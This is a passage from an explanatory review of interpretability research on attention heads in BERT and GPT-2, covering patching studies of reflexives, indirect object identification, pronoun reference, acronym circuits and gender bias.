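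All of the scores correspond to a nearly even split of attention. At a score of 0.89, the lord receives about 54% of the attention and the princess 46%. Replacing "princess" with "prince" raises the score to 0.99. Grammar rules out both nouns equally, so gender affects the attention even where it should make no difference. Lin and colleagues also found that attention was somewhat sensitive to sentence structure and that confusion was lower in deeper layers. They concluded that BERT's attention only partly reflects the grammar of reflexives, and contrasted this with earlier reading experiments in which intervening nouns had little effect on how people process reflexives.

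These results don't necessarily conflict with the success of head 5-4, because averaging over heads and layers can hide a single head that follows the rule. Suppose one head gives all its attention to the lord, while the other 143 each give 0.05 to the lord and 0.05 to the prince. The first head's layer would score 0.44 and every other layer would score 1, for a mean of 0.95. A score near 1 therefore shows that BERT's attention as a whole doesn't follow the rule, but it can't exclude a single head that does.

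An experiment on BERT gives some evidence that attention matters for reflexives. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) reports the model's accuracy on grammatical tests when all the attention weights in one layer were made equal. When a relative clause came between the reflexive and its antecedent, accuracy fell from 80% to 68% for layer 4 and to 66% for layer 5. For the other four layers tested, it stayed between 79% and 84%. In simple sentences, the same changes to layers 4 and 5 did not reduce accuracy. The experiment can't single out a head that handles coreference, because it altered every head in a layer at once and also reduced accuracy on some tests without reflexives.

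### Repeated names in GPT-2 small

The most detailed causal study of a related behaviour is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examines how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification.

Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The 99.3% compares only the two names. The model can also predict other words, and the average probability of the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on its own set of prompts.

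Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour with a circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform the task. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Its main steps can be followed through the example:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and collect this record. (S stands for "subject", which is John.) What they write changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John".
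3. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to the names. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise her name's score as the next token.

Induction heads detect the repetition in a second way. A previous-token head records at "went" that the token before it was "John". When "John" occurs again, an induction head matches it to this record and attends to "went". Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated phrase, but here the S-inhibition heads use their output to locate the first "John".

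| Class | Heads, counting from 0 | Active at | Main target of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
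| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies |

Some heads fit their classes less neatly than the table implies. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have diffuse attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

### How patching revealed the circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction, using a method called path patching. In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through everything that follows. Path patching holds the other attention heads at their original values, so the change reaches only a chosen destination, such as the final scores or another head's query. The replacement values came from sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to", where no repeated name identifies the right answer.

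Wang and colleagues identified the three name movers by patching the direct path from each head to the final scores. Patching these three heads' paths caused large drops in the logit difference. Their average attention to the right name was 0.59. The researchers also found that these heads copy the names they attend to. They passed the vectors at many names through each head's OV matrix and converted the results into scores for the next token. For all three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

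Wang and colleagues then identified the S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. When they patched all four heads at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John", which is direct evidence that the S-inhibition heads control where the name movers attend.

The S-inhibition heads send two kinds of information: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into the original run. When the altered sentence gave the wrong position but the right name, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". When it gave the right position but the wrong name, the difference fell only to 1.77. With both wrong, it fell to −3.16. Changing the position had the larger effect, which means that the heads work largely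 by passing on a location instead of a name.

An attention visualisation would be a poor guide to either of these later steps. At "to", the S-inhibition heads give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". They suppress "John" as the next word, but someone who saw the heavy line in the visualisation might conclude that they promote it.

Negative name movers attend to names much as name movers do, but they lower the score of whatever name they read. Patching them raised the logit difference because they had been lowering the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident, which would reduce the penalty when it is wrong. An attention plot of head 10.7, a negative name mover, would look like that of a name mover, since the difference is in the OV part.

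### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages from the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to supply the name and the negative name movers became less negative. One of these negative name movers, head 10.7, switched to supporting the right answer.

Eight of the heads that compensated became the backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them already behaved rather like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

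The three name mover heads are not causally necessary by the usual ablation test, but path patching shows that they contribute most to the answer when present.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average. The remaining circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. They call this property faithfulness, but a circuit can perform well while omitting heads that the model uses. They therefore also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging combinations, they found a gap as large as 3.09, against an original logit difference of 3.56, which shows that the circuit leaves out some of what the model does.

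The role of the feed-forward layers is also unexplained. The model can still do the task if any one layer after the first is removed, but it fails if all of those later layers are removed together.

### Why this is not coreference in general

The circuit tracks repeated names, which requires detecting that the token "John" occurs twice but not that both occurrences refer to the same man. The test sentences never replace a person's name with a pronoun or a description, so the circuit does not have to link "he" or "the customer" to a person.

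Wang and colleagues used their account to construct sentences that should confuse the model, by repeating the other name as well. One example puts "Mary had a good day" between a sentence saying that John and Mary went to the store and the unfinished sentence "John gave a bottle of milk to". A human reader would still easily answer "Mary", but GPT-2 small preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. A model that relies on repetition would be expected to make them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such examples could have been found without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in them.

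### Causal tests with pronouns

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) applied similar methods to pronouns in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*. They studied how models continue "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". Either "them" or "her" is possible, but "them" becomes much less likely if "bike" replaces "sister". They patched information from the "bike" version into the "sister" version and measured how far the probability of "them" fell.

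In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model released in 2025, two heads in layer 23 had the strongest effects. They attend from the last word to the people the pronoun will refer to. The more they attended to the sister relative to Mary, the more the model favoured the plural, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. Patching their keys or values at "sister" sharply reduced the probability of "them", but patching their queries had no effect. Dang and colleagues also report that the circuit carries over to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads.

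Another head, in layer 13, links "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary", the kind of pattern that drew people to BERT's head 5-4. It accounts for around 25% of the probability difference. But the patch changed "sister" to "bike" and left John, Mary and both pronouns unchanged, so it shows that the head affects the choice between "them" and "her", but not that the model uses the link from "he" to "John". Dang and colleagues regard the head as a map of coreference that may have no direct role in the prediction.

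In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep using the right pronoun for a person after another person has been mentioned. In one example, a technician "thought that he had been having a bad day", the next sentence refers to a customer as "she", and the model has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The correct answer is "he", although "she" is more recent. They used patching to find heads that promote the technician's pronoun, then set the outputs of those heads to zero at the last position. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

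| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change with random heads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 11 | 94 | 16 | −7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 | 80 | 16 | 0 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16 | 98 | 70 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 88 | 30 | −7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 23 | 98 | 86 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 100 | 96 | −4 |

In three of the six models, pronoun choice depends heavily on a small share of the heads. In Llama, the chosen heads mattered no more than random ones. The test used only 50 examples per model, but the largest drops are far too big to be due to the small sample. The heads were chosen for their effect on the prediction rather than for their attention patterns, so the result doesn't show that the heads that matter are the ones with clear lines from pronouns to antecedents.

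A correct pronoun also doesn't show that a model has traced the referent. Trinley and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a model's choice from three cues: the pronoun already used for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the pronoun stereotypically associated with the job. Across ten models, leaving out the first cue changed the fit by less than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sometimes improved it. The formula's predictions depended mostly on the other two cues. Trinley and colleagues argue that the heads they removed carry both the pronoun given in the text and the stereotype. When the two agree, as with a technician called "he", the loss of accuracy can't show which one the model relied on.

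## Acronyms: from a picture to a tested circuit

Acronyms are easier to study than pronouns because each letter comes from a specific word, so nobody has to interpret what the writer meant. In "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)", for example, the "S" comes from "Safety". In 2019, attention visualisations of GPT-2 small showed links between the letters of acronyms and their source words. In 2024, García-Carrasco and colleagues identified the heads that the same model uses to predict an acronym's letters, so the visualisations can now be compared with a causal account of nearly the same task.

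### The exemplar sentences

Vig included an acronym head among the examples in the BertViz paper and reported that it behaved similarly on other inputs. Vig and Belinkov found such a head at layer 10, head 10, and printed three of the Wikipedia sentences that produced its strongest attention.

The top-ranked sentence contains "AMSA", which GPT-2 splits into "AM" and "SA". At "AM", where the model is predicting "SA", the head attends to "Safety", the source of the "S". In another sentence, about "volatile organic compounds (VOCs)", the strongest attention goes to "volatile", which would help the model predict the "V" after the opening bracket. Vig and Belinkov suggested that the head attends to the part of the phrase that helps the model choose the next piece of the acronym.

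Each sentence ranks high because of a single large weight. In the AMSA sentence, it is the weight from "AM" to "Safety". The ranking does not measure how the head behaves at the bracket before "AM", or at "AusSAR", which appears earlier in the sentence and is an acronym for the Australian search and rescue service.

The ranking also treats each head separately, so it can't show which head matters most for acronyms. Another head might attend to the same words with a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.95 and still have more effect on the prediction. Vig and Belinkov mention that other heads detected acronyms too, but don't say which ones.

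### 800 invented acronyms

García-Carrasco and colleagues wrote 800 prompts of the form "The Cane Knee Lender (CKL". They chose words that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, the capital letter with the space before it and the rest of the word, and acronyms that it splits into three single letters. GPT-2's vocabulary treats " C" and "C" as different tokens, and the letters in the acronym have no space before them. To complete the acronym, the model has to find the right capital and convert it to the token without a space.

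Few words and acronyms meet these conditions. Of 6,775 common English nouns, 381 qualified. GPT-2 splits only 2,740 of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings into separate letters, because it has single tokens for many common combinations, such as "ABC". Leaving out strings with X, Q or U, which begin few nouns, left 1,154.

The phrases are nonsense so that GPT-2 has to take the letters from the prompt instead of recalling an acronym. It may have memorised "CPU" as the short form of "Central Processing Unit", but its training data is unlikely to have included "Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)".

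GPT-2 small does this fairly well. Its logit difference averaged 2.22 over all three letters and all the prompts. A difference of that size makes the right letter about nine times as probable as the most probable wrong letter, but the average doesn't show how often the model gets a letter right.

### Three ways to corrupt a prompt

The model predicts each letter at the token just before it. It predicts "C" at the opening bracket, "K" at "C" and "L" at "K". For each letter, García-Carrasco and colleagues made three corrupted versions of the prompt, which for the third letter looked like this:

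| What changes | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | The Cane Knee Lender (CK |
| The word that supplies the letter | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK |
| The earlier words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK |
| The letters already written | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ |

They then used activation patching. They first patched the whole residual stream at one position before one layer to follow the information through the model. Then they patched the outputs of single heads to find out what moved it.

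With "Tandem" in place of "Lender", patching the position of the capital letter in an early layer lowered the logit difference by up to 5. From layer 8 onwards, the effect shifted to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Something in the later layers must therefore carry the letter from one position to the other. Patching showed that the feed-forward layers were not relevant, as expected, because they work on one position at a time. Heads 8.11, 10.10, 9.9 and 11.4 mattered for all three letters, and García-Carrasco and colleagues call them letter-mover heads. Head 8.11 attends mostly from the last token to the capital of the word that supplies the next letter.

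Changing the earlier words had a smaller effect, spread over more heads. Information about the capital letter of "Knee" reaches the capital letter of "Lender" through several heads that attend to the previous token, mainly 4.11, 1.0 and 2.2. Heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 then move it to the last token.

Changing the letters already written had a larger effect than changing the earlier words. When the model has just written "K", that letter helps the letter movers attend to "Lender" next. According to García-Carrasco and colleagues, the heads can get the previous word's capital letter from either the earlier words or the acronym, and reading it from the acronym is easier. This would explain why changing the earlier words does less harm.

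### Running the eight heads alone

The resulting circuit has eight heads, about 5% of the model's total.

| Role | Heads | Active at | Main targets of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the next letter | 8.11, 10.10, 9.9, 11.4 | Last token | Capital of the next word |
| Pass on the previous capital | 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 | Capital letters | Previous token |
| Bring the previous capital to the last token | 5.8, with 8.11 and 10.10 | Last token | End of the previous word, capital of the next word |

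To test whether these heads are enough, García-Carrasco and colleagues mean-ablated every head in the model, then restored the circuit's heads step by step. With every head ablated, the logit difference was negative, so the model preferred a wrong letter. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. With all eight heads restored, the model performed as well as it normally does, or slightly better.

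The averages that stood in for the other heads still carried some useful information. Every prompt has the same layout, with "The" followed by three two-token words and a bracket. An average over the prompts loses the difference between "Cane" and "Wreck", but it can keep whatever follows from the layout, such as which positions hold the capitals. The test therefore shows that eight heads can supply the information that varies from prompt to prompt, but the other 136 may still supply information that all the prompts share. The test also doesn't show that each of the eight is causally necessary, since other heads might take over if one were removed, as the backup name movers do in the circuit for repeated names.

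### What the letter movers write

Patching shows that the letter movers affect the prediction, but not what they write. García-Carrasco and colleagues investigated this with a copying test like the one for the name movers, but applied it to the initial vector of each capital letter, so they needed no prompts. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent its input tokens and to score its output tokens, so, leaving out layer normalisation, the score that a head gives to output letter a after reading letter c is

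s(c, a) = eₐ · (W_OV e_c)

where e_c and eₐ are the vectors of the two tokens. If a head copies letters, the score should be highest when a and c are the same letter. In a grid with a row for each letter read and a column for each letter written, the high scores would form a diagonal.

The diagonal was faint for head 8.11 alone. It became clear when García-Carrasco and colleagues added up the grids for all four letter movers, but only if the letter being read had a space before it. Together, the heads convert " C" into "C", as the task requires.

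This is better evidence for the four heads as a group than for the most important of them, because their sum can show a clear diagonal even if one head contributes little. The method may also underestimate head 8.11, because it gives the head a letter's initial vector. In a real run, eight earlier layers would already have changed that vector.

On real prompts, the more head 8.11 attended to the correct capital, the more its output raised the score of the correct letter. This supports the copying account more directly. In this task, the head's attention weight is therefore a reasonable guide to how much it contributes, but the weight could not have shown in advance that this head was the one to examine.

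### Where the picture and the circuit agree

Both papers count from 0, so the head in the exemplars is the letter mover 10.10. The purpose that Vig and Belinkov suggested for this head is well supported, because patching it changes the prediction of the next letter, and it generally attends more to the correct capital letter than to the other two.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) also connected this head with capital letters, using a different method. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained a second network to break the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 small into a sum of simpler parts, called features, then examined the ten features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads. For head 10.10, these mostly concerned "capital letter completions", with some tracking of context.

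Neither the published exemplars nor this survey singled out head 8.11, the main letter mover, and Kissane and colleagues do not include it in their list of notable heads. This may be because acronyms are only a small part of what the head does, and it may have no single role that a survey would pick up. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists 8.11 in an earlier circuit for a task with dates, where the model has to complete a text like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

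Head 10.10 also does more than the exemplars suggest. After the model has written "CK", the head attends to "nee", the end of "Knee", as well as to the capital of "Lender". García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute this to the head's second role, which is to carry information about the previous capital. In a visualisation, the line to "nee" would look like a mistake, because the model has already written the "K" from "Knee". A ranking by the single largest weight would leave this line out whenever another was heavier.

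Many heads seem to serve more than one task. Five of the eight acronym heads (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) also belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for repeated names, where 9.9 is a name mover and 10.10 a backup name mover. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform at least two tasks. They warn that their method could miss a head's other roles if its top ten features all reflect the same one.

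In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested the sorting of the eight heads into groups by swapping weights between pairs of heads, exchanging the QK and OV parts separately. If two heads do the same job, a swap should barely change the model's predictions. From the size of the changes, they calculated a score between −1 and 1, which is higher when heads resemble members of their own group more than members of other groups. The published groups scored 0.16, compared with an average of −0.18 for random ones, so they reflect a real but loose similarity. An AI system that ran its own experiments made fifteen attempts at grouping the heads. Its best grouping scored 0.30, but the average was close to 0.

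The picture and the circuit also come from different kinds of text. None of the three exemplar sentences would qualify for the dataset of 800. "AMSA" has four letters in two tokens, GPT-2 splits "BWA" (the Baptist World Alliance, in the remaining sentence) into "B" and "WA", and "volatile organic compounds" has no capitals. Head 10.10 turns up in both studies despite this difference, which is encouraging. But because the texts differ, head 8.11 may not be the main contributor for an acronym like "AMSA".

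### Attention to the first token

At the opening bracket, the model has not yet written any letters of the acronym, so it needs the order of the three capitals to pick the first. The position vector that GPT-2 adds to each token at the start could supply this order, but head 8.11's attention hardly changed when García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position vectors of the first and third capitals. Other swaps and other letter movers gave similar results.

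They then tested a less obvious source, which an earlier analysis of a four-layer model had suggested. Later tokens in GPT-2 divide their attention among more tokens, so they tend to give less of it to the first token of the text. If a head scored all tokens equally, the third token would give the first a weight of 1/3, and the seventh would give it 1/7. The head's output at these two positions would then contain different amounts of the first token's value vector, and later heads could use this difference as a sign of position.

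The experiment had two stages:

1. In each head in turn, they swapped the weight that the first capital gives to the first token with the weight that the third capital gives to it, and measured the effect on the logit difference.
2. They selected the heads in which this swap had reduced the logit difference by at least 1%, made the swap in all of them at once, and recorded where the letter movers attended.

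Swapping the position vectors as well changed the model's average first prediction from the first letter to the third. For "Cane Knee Lender", this would mean starting the acronym with "L" instead of "C". Most of the change in head 8.11's attention came from the swapped weights rather than the position vectors. The effect was much weaker for the second and third letters, where the model can also use the letters already written. It almost disappeared when the swap involved the second capital, perhaps because neighbouring capitals differ less in the attention they give to the first token.

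The intervention is somewhat artificial because changing one of a token's weights without rescaling the others means they no longer sum to 1, as they always do in normal use. Some loss of performance was also likely because the second stage used only heads in which the swap had already reduced performance. But general damage would be more likely to blur the letter movers' attention than to redirect it from the first capital to the third, so the direction of the change is good evidence that these weights carry information about position.

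Vig and Belinkov had left this kind of attention out of their measurements because it "was not informative". Haklay and colleagues later gave their AI system a tool that reads attention patterns but ignores the first token and rescales the remaining weights, a step for which they cite Vig and Belinkov. With that tool, the system could not have seen the weights that help the model find an acronym's first letter.

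Restoring the missing lines to a visualisation would probably not have helped much. All three capitals can attend to the first token, and the information is in how much their lines differ in darkness. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that slight changes to these attention weights strongly affected head 8.11. The result covers only some heads and one task, so it doesn't show that first-token attention is informative in general.

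### How far the result reaches

The prompts all follow one template, with three capitalised words in a row. García-Carrasco and colleagues obtained the same results with made-up words, each consisting of a capital letter and one to three random lower-case tokens, but they kept the three-word pattern. Many real names include a word that the acronym skips, such as "of" in "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and the circuit may work differently for them. For a familiar acronym like "FBI", the model might rely on memory and make little use of the letter movers. The dataset deliberately leaves out such cases.

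Even within the template, the account describes average behaviour, so a circuit that restores the average logit difference may still handle some letters badly. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used the acronym task to generate prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong and to locate the components involved.

All of these experiments used OpenAI's release of GPT-2 small, and other models may perform the same task with a different set of heads. There is some evidence of this for the task with repeated names. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that another group had trained from different random starting points. At the stricter of two thresholds, the smallest set sufficient for the task contained four heads in GPT-2 small, but only two or three in the other models.

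## Gender: what the link from "she" to "nurse" shows

In "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the pronoun could refer to either person, so if an attention head links "She" to "nurse", the reason may be a gender stereotype.

Vig gave GPT-2 small this text in two versions, one ending in "She" and one in "He", and let it continue with the most probable token at each step. After "She", the model produced "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about'", which sounds like the nurse answering. After "He", it produced "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which makes the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. Vig then visualised a head that appeared to resolve coreference, in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

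Vig concluded only that the model "may encode gender bias". The earlier of the two papers on the tool went further and described the model as "heavily influenced" by the gender it associates with words, but the later paper omits that sentence.

### Other explanations for the picture

Only the pronoun differs between the two texts, so something about "She" and "He" must cause the difference in attention. But one sentence and one head leave several explanations open:

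- The head may match words with similar gender associations without linking a pronoun to a person. It might then connect "She" to "nurse" even if the text had already said that the nurse was a man.
- The pattern may be peculiar to "doctor" and "nurse", and may not hold for stereotyped occupations in general.
- Word order may explain part of it. The nurse comes last and has just been asked a question, so "nurse" would be a natural target for either pronoun. Exchanging the two nouns would test this.
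- The continuation may depend on the pronoun alone. "He" and "She" could favour different verbs whoever they refer to, and since the model always takes the most probable token, a small difference could lead to very different sentences.
- The continuation may depend on other heads, in which case this head's attention could change without affecting the text.

### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, tested whether attention affects the continuation. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and the part that does not. In their example, a drug causes headaches, and the aspirin that patients take for the headaches also affects their illness. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect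 through the aspirin. In a language model, the change is an edit to the text, and the mediator can be an attention head.

The outcome is a measure of bias. For a text u, it is

y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical continuation | u) / p(stereotypical continuation | u)

A value below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. After "The nurse said that", for example, GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y = 3.1/22.4 ≈ 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and y ≈ 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

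Total effect = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

This number exaggerates the stereotype, because "man" should make "he" more likely. A model with no preference after "nurse" would start from y = 1 and still have a total effect of 12.1. The remaining factor of about 7 comes from the stereotype, since GPT-2 makes "she" about 7 times as likely as "he" after "nurse".

### Swapping the attention of "she" and "he"

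To study attention, Vig and colleagues used sentences closer to the one about the doctor and the nurse. They took these from WinoBias, where each sentence has two occupations with opposite stereotypes, and Winogender, where each has one occupation and another participant. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", which fits the nurse, and the anti-stereotypical one is "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he". If the model ignored stereotypes, and neither pronoun in itself favoured either continuation, this edit would leave y unchanged and the total effect would be 0.

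To measure the indirect effect through one head, the researchers intervened on its weights:

1. They ran the model on the text ending in "he" and recorded the head's attention weights.
2. They ran it on the text ending in "she", with the recorded weights in place of the head's own.
3. They compared y with its value in an ordinary run on the "she" text.

They measured the direct effect the opposite way, by using the "he" text and holding the head's weights at their values for "she". They could make either change in one head, several heads or all 144.

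GPT-2 computes the same vectors for "nurse" and "farmer" whether the text ends in "she" or "he", because both words come before the pronoun. The intervention therefore changes how much the head takes from each occupation's vector but not the vector itself, which makes this a fairly clean test of routing.

The following example shows the calculation for all heads at once. The values of y are invented, but they give a total effect of 0.25, the average for GPT-2 small on the WinoBias sentences that Vig and colleagues selected.

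| Pronoun in the text | Pronoun that supplied the weights | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | 0.80 | |
| he | he | 1.00 | Total: 1.00/0.80 − 1 = 0.25 |
| she | he | 0.92 | Indirect: 0.92/0.80 − 1 = 0.15 |
| he | she | 0.88 | Direct: 0.88/0.80 − 1 = 0.10 |

In this example, 60% of the effect passes through the attention weights. The direct part could arise because "he" makes "was caring" less likely whatever occupations come before it. The two parts add up to the total here. This is not guaranteed in a non-linear network such as GPT-2, but Vig and colleagues found that it was approximately true of their measurements as well.

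### A few heads in the middle layers

When all heads were changed together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest, a compressed version called DistilGPT-2. In the other models, most of the effect of swapping the pronoun therefore passes through attention weights, as expected from the picture.

The effect was also concentrated in a few heads. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads had as much effect on WinoBias as changing all 144. The researchers chose these heads one at a time, always adding the one that increased the effect most. The first six came from layers 4 and 5, counting from 0. In a randomly initialised model, the effect was not concentrated in this way. In other sizes of GPT-2, between 6% and 8% of the heads were enough to match the full effect on WinoBias, and 4% or 5% on Winogender.

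Changing ten heads can match the effect of changing all 144, but those ten don't necessarily account for everything that attention contributes. Many of the other heads reduce the effect, so changing all 144 measures only the net result.

Layer 5, head 10, which Vig had picked out by eye from the original picture, was one of the three heads with the largest indirect effects. This is good evidence that the head matters, since the new test used many more sentences and measured the head's effect on the continuation.

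Larger models mostly had larger total effects:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | WinoBias, selected sentences | WinoBias, all sentences | Winogender, selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | | 0.05 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
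| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Vig and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce their training text more accurately and so absorb more of its bias. A smaller model might also score low because it barely connects the pronoun with either occupation.

The selection of sentences makes the effects look stronger and more consistent than they are. For each model, the researchers removed every sentence with a negative total effect, then the lowest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 WinoBias sentences, which implies that the swap shifted the model against the stereotype in about 44 of the 160. Removing negative values also guarantees a positive average, which may be why even a network with random weights scores 0.07. With all 160 sentences, the total effect in GPT-2 small is less than half as large.

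The results for BERT were less clear. BERT does not predict text from left to right, so there is no obvious way to score a continuation of several words, and the researchers tried six methods. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method but not another.

### Heads that supply the pronoun

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that lead it to choose a stereotyped pronoun. They used 5,083 sentences like "The nurse said that" and replaced components' outputs with those from the same sentence with "man" or "woman" in place of the occupation. One method measured each head's indirect effect, another tested the connections between components, and a third learned which small set of heads changed the pronoun most while leaving the model's other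 predictions largely unchanged.

Each method selected about ten heads, and all three selected five of the same ones. Most were in the last few layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the choice of sentences. The interventions also differed. Vig and colleagues exchanged only attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues exchanged whole outputs, which depend on what information a head moves as well as where it attends. A late head could attend to "nurse" and "man" equally and still have a large effect when its output is exchanged.

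Chintam and colleagues then gave selected parts of the model further training on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They measured bias on WinoBias, on their own sentences about professions, and on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. They also measured grammar with BLiMP and general performance with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In this table, positive numbers are improvements over the original GPT-2 small, in percent:

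| Part of the model trained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −44.2 | −3.9 |
| Attention in the last four layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | −12.6 | −3.4 |
| Ten heads from the third method | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −17.5 | −2.4 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −17.0 | −3.0 |

Training the chosen heads reduced the share of CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotypical sentence from 58% to 55%. Training random heads had no such benefit. On WinoBias, however, the chosen heads made almost no difference. Perplexity worsened by nearly the same amount for chosen and random heads, probably because of the extra training rather than any change to how the model handles gender.

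### Removing bias from heads

A more direct approach is to find heads that contribute to bias and weaken or remove them. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, multiplied each head's output by a number m, which is 1 in normal use and 0 if the head is removed. They then calculated how a small change in m would affect a measure of stereotyping:

bias score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

SEAT compares the model's final vectors for gendered words with its vectors for stereotyped words such as "emotional". If a head's score is positive, weakening that head slightly should reduce the association. In BERT-base and GPT-2 small, most heads scored close to 0, and a few scored much higher.

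Yang and colleagues checked these heads by comparing sentences like "women are emotional" with versions that replaced "women" with "men". In one BERT head with a positive score, the normalised attention from "emotional" to the gendered word fell from 0.0167 to 0.0073. Over 500 sentences, heads with positive scores gave significantly more attention to the gendered word in the stereotypical version, and the other heads did not. This supports a link between the bias scores and the attention patterns, but both weights in the example are so small that a visualisation would hardly show either line.

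They report that masking a few high-scoring heads reduced measured bias with little harm to language modelling. They also found heads with large negative scores, and removing these increased bias. SEAT measures distances between vectors, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean the model writes less stereotyped text.

The same change to a model can reduce bias on one measure and increase it on another. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) retrained GPT-2 small with more dropout, which earlier work had used to reduce bias. The total effect of replacing a profession with "man" or "woman" fell by about a third, but the model's preference for stereotypical sentences on CrowS-Pairs rose slightly, from 56.9% to 57.6%.

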